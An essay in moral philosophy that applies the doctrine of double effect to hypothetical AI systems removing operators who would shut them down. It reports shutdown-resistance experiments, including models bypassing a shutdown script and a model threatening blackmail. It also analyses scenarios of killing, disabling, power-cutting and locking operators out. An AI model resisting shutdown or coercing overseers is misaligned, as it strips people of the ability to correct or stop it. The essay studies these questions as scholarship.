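# When an AI removes people who stand in its way: intended harm or side effect?

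## The scenario, the question and the terms

In many accounts of how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, an AI system acts against the people who could stop it, so that they cannot switch it off, change its goals or build a rival to it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of published lists of AI risks, cites seven sources for the claim that misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals conflict with human ones, may resist attempts to control them or shut them down. In the grimmest of these accounts the people die, but the AI's plan requires only that they be unable to interfere, and killing them is one way to achieve that.

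The deaths could therefore be a means the AI uses or a side effect it expects. Moral philosophers have long debated this difference under the name "double effect", mostly in cases about doctors, soldiers and people defending themselves. Whether the AI meant to kill anyone depends largely on how one describes its plan, so two people who agree on every physical detail of the scenario can still disagree about the AI's intent.

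### Why an AI might resist shutdown

The basic argument assumes little more than an AI with a goal that lies in the future. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it will play none once someone turns it off. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives a longer version, in which a chess robot has a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) that rewards winning games. The robot wins no more games in any future where a roboticist unplugs it, so those futures score very low. If it picks the actions with the highest expected score, it will pick ones that keep it plugged in. It will also resist anyone who tries to make it value checkers, because it judges the change by its current goal and would play less chess afterward.

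People could also threaten an AI by building a rival. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that a second superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) might force the first to share the universe's resources, or might destroy it. People who have built one such system can build another, and the new one might be a match for the first even if people alone were not. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives this as a separate reason for an AI to get rid of people.

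None of this requires hatred, or even a survival instinct. In an example from another page of the same supplement, a robot sent to fetch coffee avoids a truck in the road because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were smashed. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* uses the word "aim" without implying desire. The chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate in the sense that it calculated the results of possible moves and chose those that fitted a plan for getting there.

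A real system might not act on such a reason. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that are often made together: that something would help an agent reach its goals, and that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI that gave enough weight to human wishes might likewise let people switch it off. The research group AI Impacts notes that the argument is also weaker for a system without long-term goals. The argument still has some support. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory and found that rationality would bias an agent's choices towards preserving its basic desires, even if those desires were picked at random.

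AI models have resisted shutdown in some experiments. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got past the script and went on answering between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried three leading models with clearer instructions on how to let the shutdown happen, and none resisted. Newer models have since replaced all of these. In another test, from 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to expose a fictional supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled a planned shutdown, a plan that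 depended on changing the supervisor's mind.

Written scenarios often move quickly from stopping people to killing them. Omohundro's chess robot begins by preventing people from unplugging it. If the roboticist keeps trying, it acquires the subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist". In the next sentence it becomes a killer, on the grounds that nothing in its utility function counts against murder. This shows that the robot has no reason to avoid killing, but not that its goal calls for killing, since a locked door might stop the roboticist just as permanently. A threat model on the AI Impacts wiki makes the same jump, from people being a threat to the AI's goals to the AI having a reason to destroy humanity. Karnofsky is more careful. He writes that defeating humanity could involve killing people or simply "containing" them so that they cannot interfere.

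### Ends, means and side effects

An agent's end is what it is ultimately trying to bring about. A means is something it brings about because that helps to bring about the end. A side effect is something it expects to cause but does not aim at as an end or a means. Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), from which much of the modern debate descends, counts both ends and means as strictly intended, and adds that a person can intend a means while regretting it. Her example is confining dangerous people to keep everyone else safe. This is a case of incapacitation, or making people unable to interfere, and she treats it as plainly intended.

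Double effect is the doctrine that causing a harm as an intended means or end is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The usual illustration compares a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's will with one who bombs a military target and expects the same number of civilians to die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, traditional Catholic versions absolutely prohibit the intended killing of the innocent, while a secular version can hold only that it takes more to justify. The encyclopedia traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an assailant in self-defence if the defender does not intend the death and uses no more force than necessary.

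The doctrine does not excuse a harm just because it is a side effect. Foot recalls merchants who sold cooking oil that they knew to be poisonous, and she imagines unemployed gravediggers who pass on the same oil to get work. Only the gravediggers need anyone to die, but she calls both groups murderers because earning a living justifies neither the intended deaths nor the foreseen ones. A side effect must still be in proportion to the good at stake, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require agents to look for less harmful alternatives. An AI that killed thousands of people as a side effect of protecting a chess project would fail both requirements.

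The gravediggers have nothing against their victims, yet they intend the deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) rightly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that "will AI hate humanity?" is the wrong question, because catastrophic behaviour does not imply malevolence. But an AI without malice could likewise intend to kill.

Writers on AI make much the same distinctions in different terms. A terminal goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an instrumental goal as one that matters to the agent only because it helps with something else. Similarly, harm is terminal if the AI wants the harm itself, instrumental if the harm serves another goal, and incidental if it is a by-product of pursuing a goal. Soares was describing incidental harm when he said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources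 for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The labels apply to the harm rather than to the act that causes it. For example, cutting a power line may be instrumentally useful to an AI while the deaths that follow are incidental.

### Foot's cave and the closeness problem

Foot saw that the definitions don't settle every case. A party of cavers is following a fat man towards the exit when he gets stuck in the mouth of the cave, with floodwater rising behind them. They have a stick of dynamite. In one version his head is inside the cave and he will drown with the others if they do nothing, while in another it is outside and he will survive. Suppose they use the dynamite and then argue that his death was merely a foreseen consequence, because they did not want to kill him, "only to blast him out of the cave".

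Taken literally, the plea is accurate. The open passage saves the party, and they would have escaped just as well if the man had somehow landed outside unharmed. Foot thinks the plea is ridiculous and expects defenders of double effect to reject it too. The blast and the death are too close together for anyone to intend one and merely foresee the other. She then asks what the criterion of closeness is, and leaves the question open. The lawyer H. L. A. Hart had raised the same difficulty about an operation that crushes a child's skull to save the mother in labour, since the child's death is not, strictly, a means to saving her.

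This is the closeness problem, the difficulty of saying when a harm is so tightly bound to what an agent intends that it counts as intended too. On a very strict reading of "intended", almost nobody intends to kill. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, cite Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that even the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. On a loose reading, harms that the doctrine's defenders want to treat as side effects count as intended. A surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb knows that the fetus will die, and it is not obvious why that death is less close to the operation than the death in an abortion that saves the mother's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

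The cave is a case of removing an obstacle. The party has no use for the fat man and would have walked out if he had stayed at home. The judge in the same essay, by contrast, needs somebody to hang to pacify a mob, and has an innocent man executed. An AI facing people who can switch it off is more like the cavers, since it would do as well or better if those people had never been there. Aquinas's defender would also rather not have met his assailant. The parallel with the cave is imperfect, because the fat man blocks the way with his body, whereas the operators block the AI by what they are about to do. But it is close enough that whatever one says about using the dynamite will bear on the AI.

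### The operators case

Suppose an AI is working on a long-term project. It has worked out that its operators will switch it off tomorrow, and the project will fail if they do. The AI can respond in several ways, and the methods matter here only for their effects on people.

1. Killing to disable. The AI kills the operators, and being dead is what stops them. Nothing disables them before they die.
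2. Disabling that also kills. A single act leaves the operators unable to reach the switch, and some time later they die of it. By then they have already ceased to be a threat.
3. Shared supply. The AI cuts the power to the off switch. A hospital is on the same grid, and patients die. The patients had no part in the planned shutdown.
4. Lock-out. The AI changes who has access to its controls. Nobody is hurt, but neither the operators nor anyone else can switch it off or correct it again.
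5. Expansion. The AI builds over inhabited land, and the people who live there die. It would have built in the same place if the land had been empty.

One test for plans like these, from Foot, is to ask what the agent would do if the harm did not occur. Her tram driver steers away from five people towards one, expecting to kill him. If the man finds a foothold at the side of the tunnel and survives, the driver does not then kill him with a crowbar. The judge, by contrast, must find another way to kill his victim. In Killing to disable, an operator who survived unhurt could still reach the switch, so the AI would have to try again. In Disabling that also kills, the AI would have no reason to do more if the operator survived but remained disabled. In Shared supply, the AI loses nothing if the hospital has a generator. The test shows what each plan requires, but philosophers dispute whether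 an agent intends only what its plan requires.

Shared supply closely follows one of Foot's cases, in which a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. She calls his death "clearly a side effect" because it is of no use to anyone, but she still thinks it wrong to make the gas. Lock-out resembles her example of confinement, except that the AI does the confining, and on a scale that could amount to what Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent disempowerment. They note that this is possible even if people survive and prosper.

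In Expansion, the off switch plays no part. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar future in which covering farmland with solar panels and other machine infrastructure becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining people starve. Yudkowsky and Soares think a rush to build smarter-than-human AI would most likely end in a similar way, with the AI consuming the Earth for resources and wiping out humanity in the process.

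### What is in dispute

In which of the five versions does the AI intend people's deaths, in which does it intend their loss of control, and on what grounds? Death and loss of control need separate answers because the AI can aim at loss of control without killing anyone, as in Lock-out, and can cause deaths without aiming at either, as it seems to in Expansion. Whether the AI intends death is hardest to decide when disabling people also kills them, because the cavers' plea fits that case so well.

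Existing definitions in AI safety do not settle this question. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts an AI as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. An AI can know about harm it uses as a means and harm it merely expects, so all five versions could qualify. Critch and Tsimerman do ask whether each scenario involves an intent to kill, and they classify the farmland story as unintentional killing. But in that story the machines kill some violent protesters "as pests", which looks much more like Killing to disable than like building on empty land.

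What sounds right is also an unreliable guide. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who turns a runaway trolley onto a workman, either to spare five other workmen or to spare a rare wildflower. Many people will say that the driver intended the death only in the wildflower case, though the two plans have the same structure. People are likely to react the same way to an AI that kills people to protect a trivial project.

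The question assumes that the AI has something like a plan, meaning that it represents possible outcomes and chooses its actions because of what they would lead to. It need not be conscious, and having an "aim" in Karnofsky's sense is enough. If a system lacked even this, one could still list the effects of its actions, including any deaths, but there would be no fact about which effects were means to an end.

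## The view that only stopping people is intended

The simplest answer is to accept the claim of Foot's cavers that they meant only to clear the way out. On the strict reading of intention, an agent intends only the effects its plan needs, and only under the descriptions that make them useful. An AI that kills its operators to stay switched on needs them away from the switch, so it intends to stop them and merely foresees that they will die.

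This view grew out of an account of self-defence, where many people find it natural, though it can sound like a lawyer's trick when put like this. Both a well-known critic of double effect and some of its firmest defenders have reasoned this way.

### The defender with the flame-thrower

In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas observes that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. He argues that the intended effect determines what kind of act it is morally, because the other effect is accidental. Someone who fights off an attacker may save their own life and also kill the attacker. If the defender aims to stay alive, the act is lawful, and nobody has to give up moderate self-defence to spare the attacker, since people are bound to take more care of their own lives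 than of other people's.

Aquinas forbids only private people to intend an attacker's death. People with public authority, such as soldiers or officers of a court struggling with robbers, may intend to kill, though they too sin if private hatred moves them. His view therefore requires a real difference between a defender who kills without intending the death and one who intends it, even when both strike the same blow.

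Scholars disagree about what Aquinas took that difference to be. Černý reports disputes over the Latin phrases for "in the intention" and "beside the intention", and over whether the passage states a version of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a modest interpretation, on which Aquinas forbids defenders to let the aim of killing guide their efforts, because they would then fight more viciously than defence requires. That interpretation would be little help in judging a defender who knows that only a fatal blow would work.

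Jeff McMahan (1994) gives such a case in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*. A person's only defence against an unjust and potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at the attacker from close range, which will certainly kill him. Followers of Aquinas hold that the defender can still fire intending only to incapacitate him, and McMahan, who is not one of them, finds this quite plausible. The defender needs the attack to stop, and if the attacker somehow lived but could not fight, she would have everything she wanted.

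McMahan calls the general idea the narrow conception of an intended means. An agent intends an effect only under the description that moves her to pursue it, and that description can include only what she believes is minimally necessary for her end. In a more familiar case, a bomber who doesn't know that his cousins are among some civilians can intend to bomb the civilians without intending to bomb his cousins. The narrow conception also allows an agent to intend an effect under one description but not another when she knows that both apply.

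### Bennett's terror bomber

In his 1980 lectures *Morality and Consequences*, Jonathan Bennett reaches the same conclusion by trying to say exactly how a terror bomber differs from a tactical one. He starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's view that intentions explain conduct, so what people intend depends on which of their beliefs give them their reasons for acting. That suggests a test, which is to ask each bomber whether he would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die.

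The answer depends on which of his other beliefs change too. If only that belief changes, the terror bomber still thinks the raid will break the enemy's morale, and both men fly. If every connected belief changes, both stay at home, because the tactical bomber has to imagine that the civilians survive because his bombs miss the factory. To separate the two men, Bennett has to change the belief about the deaths and any beliefs about their effects, but keep the beliefs about their causes. The terror bomber then expects morale to hold and cancels the raid, while the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory and goes ahead.

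So far the test gives the usual answer, that only the terror bomber intends the deaths. Bennett then applies it to separate parts of a single outcome. He imagines a politician who breaks up a trade union so that it cannot call a strike in December. The politician is sure that a union broken up for a month will never re-form, but he would have done the same if he had expected it to recover in January. He therefore intends the union to be out of action for December and only foresees that it will stay that way. Killing a union means putting it out of action permanently, so he has knowingly killed this one without intending to. This reasoning relies on the principle that anyone who intends an outcome with two parts must intend both parts.

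The same goes for the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. He has no hope of achieving this without killing them, but by Bennett's test he intends only the temporary appearance of death.

A man can intend to pull a trigger without intending to kill his wife, even if pulling the trigger and killing her are the same act. So even if bombing these people is the same act as killing them, it doesn't follow that the bomber intends to kill them. Gilbert Harman offered a better objection, which is that we should not divide an intention more finely than the agent does in his own thoughts. If a bomber has only ever thought of the civilians as dead, and never as out of action for a while and then for good, we can't say that he intends one part without the other. Bennett accepts this but thinks it makes little difference, because it wouldn't apply to a bomber who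 had once idly imagined the dead getting up again and so had drawn the distinction.

Bennett regards his own results as absurd, and infers that a concept which yields them should not be relied on in basic moral thinking. He does not conclude that terror bombers are less guilty than we thought. He adds that he would be "astonished" if moralists who rely on the distinction accepted his results.

### Craniotomy and the opposite use of the same reading

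Three Catholic philosophers, Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001), have accepted much of this view. In *"Direct" and "Indirect"*, they argue that a person who acts deliberates over proposals and chooses one. The person intends whatever the chosen proposal contains, both the end and the means. Everything else is a side effect, however certain it is and however closely it accompanies the act.

In one of their examples, a farmer castrates his calves so that they will grow fat and manageable. He knows this will make them sterile, and an observer couldn't tell from his movements whether he was fattening or sterilising them. But sterility is neither his end nor his means, and he would keep some of the animals fertile if that paid better. In another example, a woman with a stutter testifies at her brother's trial. She stutters in giving evidence but doesn't intend to. If these descriptions are right,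 an effect's physical closeness to what someone intends is not enough to make it a means.

Finnis and colleagues apply the account to craniotomy, the skull-crushing operation in Hart's example, which was meant for cases where the baby's head was too large for delivery and both mother and child would otherwise die. Catholic moralists traditionally condemned it as a direct killing, although they allowed the removal of a cancerous womb. Finnis and colleagues think the surgeon need not intend the death, because the proposal can be to change the dimensions of the head and remove the child, and the death contributes nothing to that. They point out that the surgeon would perform exactly the same operation if the baby had already died in the birth canal, and would have no reason to do so if the purpose were to end the baby's life.

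Some object that anyone watching can see the surgeon kill the baby. Finnis and colleagues answer that an onlooker sees causes and effects, whereas the moral character of an act depends on what the person doing it has chosen. Bennett's test also implies that a surgeon performing a craniotomy need not intend the baby's death. He takes this as a reason to stop looking for a moral line between crushing the head and removing the womb, at least one based on intention. Finnis and colleagues keep the absolute ban on intentionally killing the innocent and conclude that people have misapplied it. They would extend the ban further than tradition does, to executions and to enemy soldiers, whom an army may kill only if it does not intend their deaths. Such a strict ban is much easier to accept if few killings count as intentional.

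Aquinas might not have agreed. The Virtue Blog's *Aquinas, self defense, and the new natural law* (2016) argues that Grisez and Finnis have misread his article on self-defence.

### Disabling that also kills

When the operators are disabled first and die later, the strict reading clearly implies that the AI intends to disable them and only foresees their deaths, like the defender with the flame-thrower. As Foot's test showed, the AI would lose nothing if the operators lived on, still disabled. In the terms that Finnis and colleagues use, its proposal includes disabling them but not their deaths.

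The two cases match only if the burns stop the attacker before they kill him, and McMahan doesn't specify which happens first.

### Killing to disable

When death itself stops the operators, the strict reading again seems at first sight to clear the AI of intending their deaths. On that reading, an agent intends only what is minimally necessary for its end, and the AI doesn't need anyone to die, since a locked door would protect the project equally well. Bennett's treatment of the union supports the same conclusion, because being dead includes being out of action tomorrow and being out of action ever after, and only the first of these prevents tomorrow's shutdown.

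But an AI can choose an outcome as its means even when it could get what it needs another way. A woman who needs to get to Edinburgh could take a bus, but once she decides to go by train, she intends to take the train. Finnis and colleagues describe a spy who discovers that his house guest knows of his treason. He needs only her silence and would much rather not lose her company, but he reluctantly decides to kill her, pushes her over a cliff and checks that she is dead. Finnis and colleagues hold that he intends her death, because killing her is precisely what he chose to do, whatever he felt about it and whatever purpose it served.

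They make a related point about a doctor who tries to kill a patient to end her suffering. If the attempt fails but relieves the pain, the doctor may well stop there, which suggests that the death was never strictly needed. But the doctor still tried to kill her. What an agent would do if the victim survived is therefore evidence of its intention but not proof. The same is true of Foot's test of whether the agent would try again.

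Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, uses this reasoning against Bennett. The terror bomber needs only a convincing scene of slaughter, but he has to produce it somehow. He does so by killing people rather than by using holograms or mind-altering drugs, so killing is one of his means.

McMahan had already seen a difficulty with such replies. If killing the civilians is the bomber's means of making them look dead, then killing the attacker may be the defender's means of incapacitating him, and the strict reading loses the case that made it attractive. One answer is that if the burns disable the attacker before he dies, his death is not what stops him. Perhaps the bombed civilians also look dead because of their injuries, and would look the same if they were barely alive, in which case Delaney's argument is weaker than it seems. But in Killing to disable, no earlier injury stops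 the operators, because they can reach the switch until they die.

Finnis and colleagues deny, though, that a bad effect is a means just because it brings about the good one. When a soldier throws himself on a grenade, the destruction of his body as it absorbs the shrapnel saves his comrades. But he chooses to be a shield, not to be destroyed, and would have shielded them just as well if he had lived. Whether the bad effect is a means depends on which feature of the outcome the agent relied on. An AI resembles the spy if, because dead people cannot press a switch, it picks the option in which the operators are dead, but not if it wrongly expected the same act to disable them before it killed them.

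Bennett could reply that even the spy intends only that his guest be out of action for as long as she might betray him. This reply is consistent, but it fits the AI less well than the politician. The politician cares about a single month, whereas the AI has a long-term project, and operators who recovered next week could try to switch it off again. The permanence that Bennett excludes from the intention may therefore be part of how the AI's plan succeeds. In a second version of the flame-thrower case, the attacker has struck repeatedly, and the defender fires partly to prevent future attacks. McMahan thinks she intends the attacker's death in this version. Lifelong paralysis would protect her too, so his verdict must rest on what she has chosen rather than on what she strictly needs.

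Harman's restriction also counts against Bennett's reply. If the AI's plan represents the operators only as dead, and does not separately represent them as unable to act, then the plan does not contain a narrower intention only to stop them.

The strict reading therefore comes in two forms. In the first, an agent intends only what its end requires, so the AI intends the deaths in neither Disabling that also kills nor Killing to disable. In the second, an agent intends whatever means it has chosen, so the AI intends the deaths in Killing to disable but not those in Disabling that also kills. The second form is more believable, because the existence of a gentler means does not change what the agent did with the one it used.

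### Does the strict reading permit too much?

The main objection to this view is that it implies almost nobody ever intends to kill. As McMahan observes, people's ends very rarely require, in the strictest sense, that someone die. Agents could narrow their intentions so that hardly any killing would be condemned as intentional under double effect. *Plans and their Accomplishment* illustrates this with someone who accepts instructions to enter a zoo at night and shoot the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. Charged with murder, he argues that he intended only to kill a mammal, and that its being human was irrelevant to him.

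Counting the chosen route as intended, as Finnis and colleagues do, brings some killings back within the doctrine, but not all. Delaney describes a case devised by Mark Johnston and reports in *The Doctrine of Double Effect* (2015) that David Lewis independently constructed a similar one. Enemy commanders in a war room can see only screens that register nuclear explosions over their cities, and they will surrender when the screens show one. The blast alone brings about the surrender, so the civilians' deaths are neither needed nor chosen as a means to anything. Yet the bombing seems at least as bad as ordinary terror bombing. Disabling people in a way that also kills them has the same structure, because the disabling achieves the aim and the deaths contribute nothing to it.

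Another worry is that agents could pick whichever description of their intentions flatters them. The theologian Jean Porter (1996) argued against Grisez that without some objective basis, such as the order of causes and effects, an agent could always describe an intention by the good it was meant to achieve. Finnis and colleagues reply that people can lie about their choices, even to themselves, but cannot change a choice by redescribing it. They imagine a man who welcomes an assault as a chance to kill an enemy he has long hated, and a shopkeeper who has publicly threatened to kill the next robber but aims at a suspect's shoulder and hits his heart. Onlookers would probably misjudge both, but there is still a fact about what each was trying to do.

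That answers the charge of manipulation, but an honest agent with a narrow plan is a harder problem. O'Brien and Koons, in *Objects of Intention*, argue that on this theory a description of an act belongs to an agent's proposal only if the agent conceives and adopts a plan that includes it. They point out that Finnis raised a similar complaint in 1973. He worried that Grisez's early method, which relied on asking what people would do in imaginary circumstances, would let someone committing suicide claim to be choosing only "a long space of peace and quiet". Finnis later dropped the criticism, but O'Brien and Koons think he was right to make it.

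Their point raises a particular problem for AI. A person planning a killing can hardly avoid thinking of it as one. An AI might represent its operators only as possible sources of interruption, and choose an action because it reduces interruptions to zero. On the strict reading, such a system would not intend anyone's death, precisely because people figured so little in its plan.

*Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021), a book-length defence of double effect, holds that critics have exaggerated this problem and that the doctrine does not need an added criterion of closeness.

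The usual reply is that a killing can be gravely wrong without being intentional. Finnis and colleagues discuss a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect its insurance. The passengers' deaths are no part of his proposal, so he does not intend them, but his willingness to cause them is still gravely wrong. They also discuss a surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb when waiting a few weeks would have saved the baby at little extra risk to her. They consider this unjust to the baby and are prepared to call it homicidal, although the death is a side effect. They think that a doctor who lets a patient die while he closes a business deal may sin more gravely than a shopkeeper who kills the mobster extorting money from her.

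On this approach, an AI that killed its operators to protect a project would have no excuse in any version of the case, because it would not be resisting an unjust attack, as Aquinas's defender is. People who switch off a system they are responsible for are not attacking anyone.

The reply does keep the strict reading from condoning massacres, but it somewhat weakens the doctrine it was meant to serve. O'Brien and Koons observe that the doctrine must now rely on proportion to rule out much of what it used to rule out by intention. Boyle conceded in 1977 that some of the abortions Judith Jarvis Thomson had defended were indirect killings, but objected that their benefits were not proportionate. He and his colleagues also hold that no amount of one basic good, such as life or knowledge, is rationally preferable to any amount of another. It is hard to see how they can weigh a death against what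 the act was meant to achieve.

The reply doesn't help someone who wants only to classify the harm, because it accepts the classification and rejects only the verdict. On the strict reading, the AI intended to incapacitate the operators in "Disabling that also kills" and intended nothing for the hospital patients in "Shared supply", but both sets of deaths are side effects. The hospital deaths might even count as worse on grounds of proportion, if there were more of them.

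## The view that a killing inseparable from the stopping is intended

Many people will feel that the strict reading is too lenient on the AI. If an AI knows that the act that stops its operators will also kill them, its claim that it intended only to stop them seems no better than the cavers' plea. On the rival view, an agent intends a death whenever the death is too close to what it openly aims at. Defenders of this view have to define "too close" so that it covers the cave but not Foot's tram, where the death is just as certain but is generally considered a side effect.

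They also have to do so without first deciding which acts are wrong. Delaney calls that mistake "backsolving", which means judging an act and then sorting its effects into intended and foreseen to fit the judgment. Such a criterion would be useless for an AI, because the answer would depend on how much we already disliked what the AI did.

### Foot's suggestion and Bennett's candidates

Foot's first suggestion was that anything very close to what we literally aim at counts as part of the aim. Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, a Polish survey of the debate, finds two arguments behind it. If crushing a child's skull and killing the child are one event, nobody can want that event under one description and not want it under another. If they are two events, they are too close together for anyone to intend the first and merely foresee the second. Either argument would make the deaths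 in Killing to disable intended. In Disabling that also kills, there are clearly two events, perhaps a day apart, and Foot's "very close" doesn't specify how long the gap must be for the death to fall outside the aim.

Bennett tried out several relations that were more exact, including sameness of act. On a common view of action, steering the tram and killing the man on the other track are the same act, since the driver makes only one movement. But if that made the death intended, the AI in Shared supply would intend the patients' deaths too, because it killed them by cutting the power. Causal necessity could also make the patients' deaths intended, since they may be just as inevitable as the operators'. Logical necessity would make even the death in a craniotomy a side effect, because a miracle could in principle mend the crushed skull.

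Sameness of event works better as a test, but it fails if events are divided more finely in time. The skull breaks a fraction of a second before the child dies, so the two could count as separate events. By the same reasoning, even the terror bomber could separate his explosion from the deaths. Chyrowicz finds this difficulty in Bennett and in Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, who argued in a 2015 review that the proposed solutions to the closeness problem fall short.

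Bennett eventually settled, without much enthusiasm, on a test of what an ordinary person would find inconceivable. We can easily imagine technology that keeps a fetus alive outside the womb, but we have no idea what restoring a person burnt to a cinder would be like. By this test, the deaths in Disabling that also kills are normally side effects, because anyone can picture doctors saving the disabled operators. In Killing to disable, the answer depends on whether anyone can picture the same act leaving the operators alive but stopped.

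Nelkin and Rickless object that the test fails in harder cases. Suppose a bomber targets a weapons store in the basement of a building full of civilians. One can imagine the civilians surviving, yet their deaths seem too close to the destruction of the store to be a side effect. People also differ in what they can conceive. Applied to an AI, the test also has the odd result that a medical advance could change what the AI had intended without changing its plan.

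### What the harm consists of

FitzPatrick (2006) offers the most carefully developed criterion in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*. He asks whether the state of affairs an agent aims at merely causes the harm or constitutes it. When a driver turns a runaway trolley, its new course causes a death further down the line. When the cavers use their dynamite, the man's being killed consists in his being blown to bits, rather than being a later effect of it. The cavers therefore can't aim at one without aiming at the other, just as nobody can aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target.

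FitzPatrick avoids Bennett's difficulty by comparing states of affairs rather than acts. Turning the trolley may be the same act as killing the man, but the trolley's new course and the man's death are two different states. Certainty makes no difference to whether the death is intended, because a trolley driver can know that the man will die without intending it. As Foot recognised, regret makes no difference either.

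FitzPatrick would deal with Killing to disable in two steps. He would first say, as Delaney also does in answer to Bennett, that the agent has chosen killing as its means. But a cleverer agent could reply that its means was only to change people's bodies enough to stop them, and that this change also happened to kill them. FitzPatrick thinks that only an account of closeness can answer this reply. His account answers it in Killing to disable because nothing stops the operators before they die, so the bodily change that stops them is the same change that constitutes their being killed.

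He would reach the opposite verdict in Disabling that also kills. He describes a woman who cuts an attacker to distract him while she escapes, knowing that he will bleed to death later because no medical help is available. The cut and the death are separate events, and the first only leads to the second, so she can intend the cut without intending the death. But she would intend his death if she shot to kill in order to immobilise him.

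Between these two cases there is a range in which the victim dies after an hour, a minute or a second. FitzPatrick admits that his account gives no sharp answer there, but says that we can tell day from night despite dusk. That is fair, but his account still implies that an AI's deadly act could change from intended killing to side effect simply because its victims took longer to die, and it is hard to believe that the delay matters so much in itself. FitzPatrick can give the usual reply, as he does about Bennett's politician, that an unintended harm may still be completely unjustified.

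Chyrowicz raises a different objection. Removing a womb does not in general constitute anyone's death, but removing this woman's womb, when the fetus can't survive outside it, arguably does. How we classify the harm would then depend on how much of the situation we describe. FitzPatrick answers that the two events happen to different things, since an organ is removed and a fetus dies. He compares pulling away a plank that someone is standing on. The person falls at once, but the injury doesn't consist in the plank's removal. The same answer works for Shared supply, where the AI acts on a power line and the patients die in a hospital.

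This view works less well when the AI acts on a whole place. FitzPatrick holds that a bomber who destroys an entire area to kill one militant also intends the deaths of the civilians there, because destroying an area includes destroying its occupants. He accepts that their presence is of no use to the bomber. In Expansion, people killed when the land was cleared might count as intended victims, while people who starved afterwards would not, though the AI would have built there in either case. This seems to make "intended" too broad.

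### What makes the plan succeed

In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, Alexander Pruss focuses on what agents accomplish rather than what they intend. He concedes that the man who shot the zookeeper may not have intended to kill a human being, because merely knowing a fact doesn't make it part of one's plan. But the man accomplished the death of a particular mammal, which was the death of a human being. Accomplishment, unlike intention, doesn't depend on how anyone describes what was done. Pruss therefore proposes that an act is wrong in itself when the agent accomplishes an evil, meaning that the evil is part of what fulfils the plan.

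Another of his examples is closer to how an AI might operate. A chief executive tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and means it literally. The subordinate bombs a competitor's offices and gets the contract. The executive planned only that her order would start some process that won the contract. Because that process turned out to be a bombing, she accomplished a bombing.

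This view helps with the AI that represents its operators only as possible sources of interruption. Its plan succeeds when the interruptions stop, and in the Killing to disable case they stop because the operators are dead. The AI has accomplished those deaths even if it never represented them as deaths.

In Disabling that also kills, Pruss's account implies that the AI accomplishes the disabling but not the deaths, because a cause is never identical with its effect. Similarly, he holds that someone who throws a bystander in front of a trolley to stop it accomplishes the impact but not the death it causes. Pruss still condemns the act because the impact itself puts an innocent person in grave danger without their consent. An AI that disabled people in a deadly way would be open to the same criticism.

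Pruss replaces intention with accomplishment rather than showing that we intend more than we thought. He says that the executive did not intend the bombing, even if she knew it was coming, because she didn't care how she got the contract. He also leaves open how finely we should divide accomplishments. If the operators' inability to act and their death are two states rather than one, even the AI in Killing to disable accomplishes only the first, and the closeness problem returns as a problem about how to count states.

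### The nature of the act

O'Brien and Koons hold that some acts are lethal by nature and that nobody can choose such an act without intending its lethality. Their principle concerns basic powers, which are things an agent can do without doing something else first. Some are natural, like moving a hand, and others come with training, like a surgeon's skills. Each power has essential constituents, which are results that using it is normally enough to produce. Whatever their plans, people who use a power intend its essential constituents, provided that those who have the power normally know about them.

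In O'Brien and Koons's main example, Jones shoots Smith in the head at point-blank range and claims that he proposed only to incapacitate him. They reply that death is a normal part of what such a shot does, so Jones intends to kill, even though someone might survive. Phineas Gage survived an iron rod going through his skull in 1848, but a person who did the same thing to someone else as a stunt, relying on Gage's example, would still intend to kill. By "normal" they mean part of a thing's nature, not frequent. Having two legs is normal for a duck in this sense, and would remain so even if a disease left every duck with one.

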